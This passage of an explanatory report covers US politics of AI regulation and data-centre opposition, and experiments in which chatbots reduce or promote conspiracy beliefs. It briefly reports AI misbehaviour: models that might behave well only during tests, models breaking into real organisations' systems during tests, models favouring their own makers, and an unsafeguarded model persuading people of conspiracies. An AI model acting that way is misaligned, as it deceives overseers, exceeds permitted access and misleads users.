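- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte gives protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership as reasons for it.

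Obernolte and Trahan also made an argument about legitimacy when they released an earlier draft in June, writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Davis used stronger language in the 2025 fight over state laws, telling Nguyen that "AI oligarchs" wanted to "harm kids for profit, and cancel conservatives". Davis accused a powerful group of harmful aims but did not describe a secret agreement. Greene has links to QAnon, but the reason she gave, that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, is one many AI safety researchers would accept.

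At local hearings on data centres, Adhikari found that critics talked mostly about electricity, infrastructure and water. Some of what they said was false. Many cited Morrow County, Oregon, where Amazon agreed in March 2026 to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit over nitrates in the groundwater. Amazon was one of 17 defendants and did not admit guilt. The state had identified the contamination by 1990, two decades before the county's first data centre opened, and no official study has shown that it made anyone ill. Yet in April a speaker told a Michigan House committee that Amazon's data centre had caused "a 46% increase in rare cancers". The speaker gave legislators bad information, but the claim is not a conspiracy theory because it alleges no plot.

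Opponents of AI rules and of the data centre protests have made clearer accusations of a plot. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". He compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which he blamed on his enemies' "foul play and illegal conduct". The Republican leaders of the House energy committee asked for an inquiry into Chinese funding of data centre opponents. They relied partly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cruz withdrew his compromise on state AI laws shortly before the 99 to 1 vote. PBS reported that he blamed China and "radical left-wing groups", among others, and did not mention the Republican governors who opposed the ban.

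These accusations could make regulation less legitimate to people who trust Trump or Cruz, because a rule made in response to a hoax would not seem worth obeying. Safety groups' conspiracy-minded allies do not appear to have caused the accusations. Those allies may do more to help critics such as Caruso (*The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies*, 2026), because anyone who repeats an invented cancer statistic gives them a real example to cite.

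### Data-centre moratoria and rules on testing

Opponents of data centres have won restrictions much faster than supporters of rules on AI models. Communities rejected or restricted more than 70 data centre projects in the first four months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Spectator. In Congress, 11 AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

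A national moratorium on building new data centres has also gained support. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, backed one in June, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026). A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that it was not on the committee's agenda. On 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a moratorium, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026).

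Moratoria and rules on testing address different risks:

| Risk | Data-centre moratorium | Testing, audits and incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on local water and power, noise | Prevents new harm while it lasts | No effect |
| Use of AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks | Little effect on existing models | Can find dangerous abilities before release and failures afterwards |
| Loss of control over AI | Could slow the training of new models if it covered enough computing power | Can find warning signs, though a model might behave well only during tests |
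| Surveillance | Little effect, because existing data centres can process the recordings | Little effect unless the rules cover how customers use a model |

A company can avoid a local moratorium on data centres by building in the next county. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but companies could still build abroad, and Resilience's *Communities are winning the fight against AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 data centres already operate in the United States. A national moratorium might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but that would help only if they and the companies used the time well. Testing a model also changes little if nobody has the power to delay its release after a bad result.

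Conspiracy theories probably explain little of the focus on data centres. *The AI Prison Planet* (DeWeese, 2026) connects data centres to a surveillance state and "globalist agendas", but most opponents worry about water and their bills, and would object anyway. The populists who wrote to Trump in May 2026 asked for testing rather than a moratorium.

Populists may have had more influence on whether federal rules override state ones. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft contained provisions to override state AI laws. The ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 had the same purpose. In December, Transformer reported that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force. The revised bill set no binding federal safety standards and had not become law. The change fits what Bannon's side wanted, but many Democrats wanted it too.

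### Do the reasons matter if the rule is sound?

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon works just as well even if some of the voters who demanded it think AI is demonic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people in divided societies often agree on a particular law without agreeing on why it is right, and calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. If lawmakers accepted only supporters who shared their reasons, they could form very few coalitions. The coalition that defeated the ban on state AI laws included people worried about blasphemy, children, copyright and states' rights.

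Critics reply that rules adopted for false reasons are badly aimed and easily reversed. Caruso compares restrictions on data centres to bans on fracking (extracting gas by breaking up underground rock). According to Caruso, legislators passed the fracking bans in response to a fear that "had already outlived its factual basis".

The stronger criticism is that mistrustful support can aim regulation at the wrong target. Farms, food processors and wastewater from the local port also contributed to the nitrates in Morrow County. A council that blamed only the data centre might ban new ones and leave most of the pollution in place. Similarly, voters who think a secret group controls AI might demand that the government punish the group's supposed members, which would not make any model safer.

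The history of fracking is weaker evidence for the claim about reversal. New York banned the practice in 2014 and wrote the ban into law in 2020. The science is also less settled than Caruso suggests. He calls the contamination claims about Pavillion, Wyoming, false, but Stanford researchers concluded in 2016 that fracking had affected the groundwater there.

American courts generally review agency rules more strictly than economic regulations passed by legislatures. They usually uphold a legislature's regulation if any legitimate reason could justify it, even if the legislators had a worse one in mind, but agencies have to give reasons that fit the evidence. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration's repeal of a car-safety rule because officials had not adequately justified it. An agency could therefore lose an AI testing standard in court if it had based the standard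 on a false claim. A later administration would struggle to repeal one based on good evidence.

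## What reduces conspiracy belief without dismissing real risks?

Evidence that answers a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory can weaken the belief, while calling it a conspiracy theory does little. Most of the support comes from experiments in which people talked to an AI chatbot, which is awkward when the theory is about AI. Few researchers have studied whether people who give up a false theory keep their reasonable worries about the same subject.

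### The label "conspiracy theory"

*Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) reports two experiments in which calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" made little difference to whether people believed it, though people often assume the label discredits a claim. In one, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were to be true. Some read that the claims were "conspiracy theories" and others that they were "ideas", and both groups gave the speculative claims an average of 2.46 out of 5. The label also made no significant difference to ratings of real plots, such as the US government's mind-control experiments. In the other experiment, 802 people read a news story about an invented Canadian scandal, with either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations" in the headline, and found the accusations about equally believable (4.81 and 4.89 out of 7).

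In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) repeated the first experiment with 170 people and also found almost no effect. In three further studies, people preferred the label for statements they found less believable. Use of the label seems to be more a consequence of disbelief than a cause of it.

Open contempt may have more effect. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, 48% strongly supported the idea that Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing John F. Kennedy when the question avoided the term "conspiracy theory", compared with 30% when it called the idea unjustified and "just another conspiracy theory". But the second version asked whether people agreed with the dismissal rather than the idea, which may explain part of the difference. Some people may also have hidden their belief.

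The label "conspiracy theory" is useful for sorting claims, but it is a poor answer to someone who believes one. It can also damage the speaker's credibility, as it did when scientists writing in *The Lancet* applied it to a possible laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, as well as to a bioweapon plot.

Another approach is prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) tested a warning that conspiracy theories are themselves part of a plot, for example that fossil fuel interests secretly spread climate denial. They tested it on 720 people with theories about COVID-19 vaccines and on 1,077 with theories about climate change. Neither this warning nor ordinary prebunking reduced belief in the theories, but the warning increased belief in the plot it described. Responding to fears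 about data centres by blaming a Chinese campaign could therefore give people a second poorly supported belief without removing the first.

### Conversations about evidence

Corrections usually have small effects on conspiracy beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported much larger effects among 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described a theory and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to their evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes.

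Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who had discussed their theory became about 20% less confident in it. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment two months later, the effect had not faded. However, only 27% of those who had discussed their theory in that experiment had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing it.

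About 1.2% of participants named a plot that really happened, and the model did not significantly reduce their belief in it. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the method leaves well-founded suspicions intact, but the group was so small that the estimate is uncertain by more than 40 points in either direction.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversation works by changing one feature at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in six versions of the conversation, measured on the same scale.

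| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the model still called the theory false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, was clearly less effective. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or length might still matter a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence, citing an earlier experiment in which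 people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds by a similar amount.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a theory and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. OpenAI's standard version was about as effective in both directions. When the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

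A chatbot's success in persuading somebody is not evidence that it is right, so it is sensible for a believer to want to check its claims. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) found that chatbots that have not been set up to challenge conspiracy theories differ markedly in how far they do so.

### Events that are still unfolding

Claims about AI often concern recent events, for which there is little settled evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method in the days after two shootings. One experiment involved 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The other involved 1,042 people with such views about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. The researchers assigned half the participants to discuss their theory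 with Google's Gemini, a quarter to read a list of 15 facts, and a quarter to debate cats versus dogs with the model.

| Extra fall in belief among people who discussed their theory | Trump shooting | Kirk shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the cats and dogs group | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Compared with the fact list group | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 experiments. More people dropped out of the conversations about the shootings than out of the other groups, but the researchers counted everyone who left as showing no change, so the dropouts did not inflate the main results.

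Few facts were available about the man who shot at Trump, and the model's replies about him more often included advice to be cautious and look for credible sources. Its replies about Kirk's killer used the greater amount of information available. But in 34 conversations its replies wrongly denied that anyone had murdered Kirk, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting. A model with outdated information could make similar mistakes about AI companies, whose products and secrets change from month to month.

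The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations affected how people thought about later events. Two months after the first experiment, police found another gunman hiding near Trump. People who had discussed their theory with the model were less likely than other participants to say that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a shooting at a church in Michigan, found no significant effect.

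Less suspicion is not always an improvement. The conversations about Trump also reduced belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" when the gunman's motives really were unknown. They did not increase trust in the official explanation, which suggests that people had not simply become more trusting. But a correction that made people expect openness from the authorities could leave them less prepared for a real cover-up.

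### When the theory accuses the chatbot's maker

No published experiment seems to have tried to correct conspiracy theories about AI itself. Zhao's experiments showed people such theories but did not test a rebuttal. Participants in the other studies could often choose their own theory. At least one evidently chose a theory about technology, since the model's reply included "General mistrust of billionaires or tech is not evidence", but the quote doesn't show whether the reply reduced the participant's belief.

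Someone who thinks OpenAI is part of a plot has little reason to accept a denial from ChatGPT. Costello and colleagues combined data on 2,594 people from three experiments and found that conversations with a chatbot worked less well on people with low trust in AI, but still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than in the control group. However, doubting a chatbot's reliability is much milder than believing that its maker is one of the conspirators.

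DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether an accusation of political bias makes ChatGPT less persuasive. In their study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

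Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less, and the share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read this warning also wrote more and argued more. The warning only accused ChatGPT of leaning towards the other party. An accusation that its maker wants to control the population could weaken persuasion much more.

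Some distrust of what a chatbot says about its maker is justified. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers more favourably than other companies' models did, after allowing for how positive each model was in general. Their scores ranged from 0.15 for xAI to 0.04 for OpenAI, where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The experiment cannot show whether the companies intended this, and it did not involve conspiracy theories. But it does give people a reason to check other sources when they ask ChatGPT whether OpenAI has done something wrong.

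A neighbour or a safety group can reply in place of a chatbot, with a short written answer that cites court filings, public records or the company's critics, so that the believer can check the evidence without having to trust the sender. A chatbot from another company might also help, unless the believer suspects the whole industry.

### A reply about data centres

Suppose somebody says that AI data centres are built to control the population. It makes sense to ask first what convinced them, since the successful conversations dealt with people's own evidence. If they mention roadside cameras and Larry Ellison, a reply could read:

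> You're right that the surveillance is real. Cameras record the licence plates of drivers who aren't suspected of anything, and police can search those records. Ellison, whose company is helping to build AI data centres, did say that citizens would behave better because AI would help to record them constantly. But that doesn't show that data centres exist to control people. They also run chatbots and business software that companies sell, and their owners compete with each other. A shared secret plan would need thousands of people to stay quiet, and employees of these companies have already told reporters about models the companies were holding back. A contract or an internal document describing the plan would be real evidence. Have you seen one? Blocking a new data centre wouldn't stop the cameras, because existing data centres can process the recordings. Strict limits on who can search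 the records would protect you better. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had planned that. Experts disagree about whether more powerful AI could escape human control. Independent testing is worth having even if nobody is plotting anything.

The reply acknowledges that the surveillance exists because denying it would be false and would give the person a good reason to ignore the rest. It describes what evidence would point to a plot, so the person can see that the answer is not fixed in advance. For catastrophic risk, it uses a real incident instead of a company head's warning because real incidents seemed to work better with conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

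A believer worried by the secrecy agreements in Hermantown, Minnesota, would need different facts. They would be right that officials had kept information from residents, which is a good argument for disclosure rules but not evidence of a plan to control anyone.

A reply to a conspiracy belief can be useful even if the person keeps the belief. Biddlestone and colleagues describe research in which people with a strong conspiracy mentality were more likely to oppose wind farms, but a short message about the benefits made them more willing to support the farms. Similarly, someone who still suspects a plot might support limits on camera searches or independent tests of AI models.

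Nobody has tested this reply. A fair test would measure people's belief in the plot, concern about surveillance and concern about AI catastrophe before and after they read it. The reply would succeed if belief in the plot fell but the two concerns, which it is not meant to reduce, did not.
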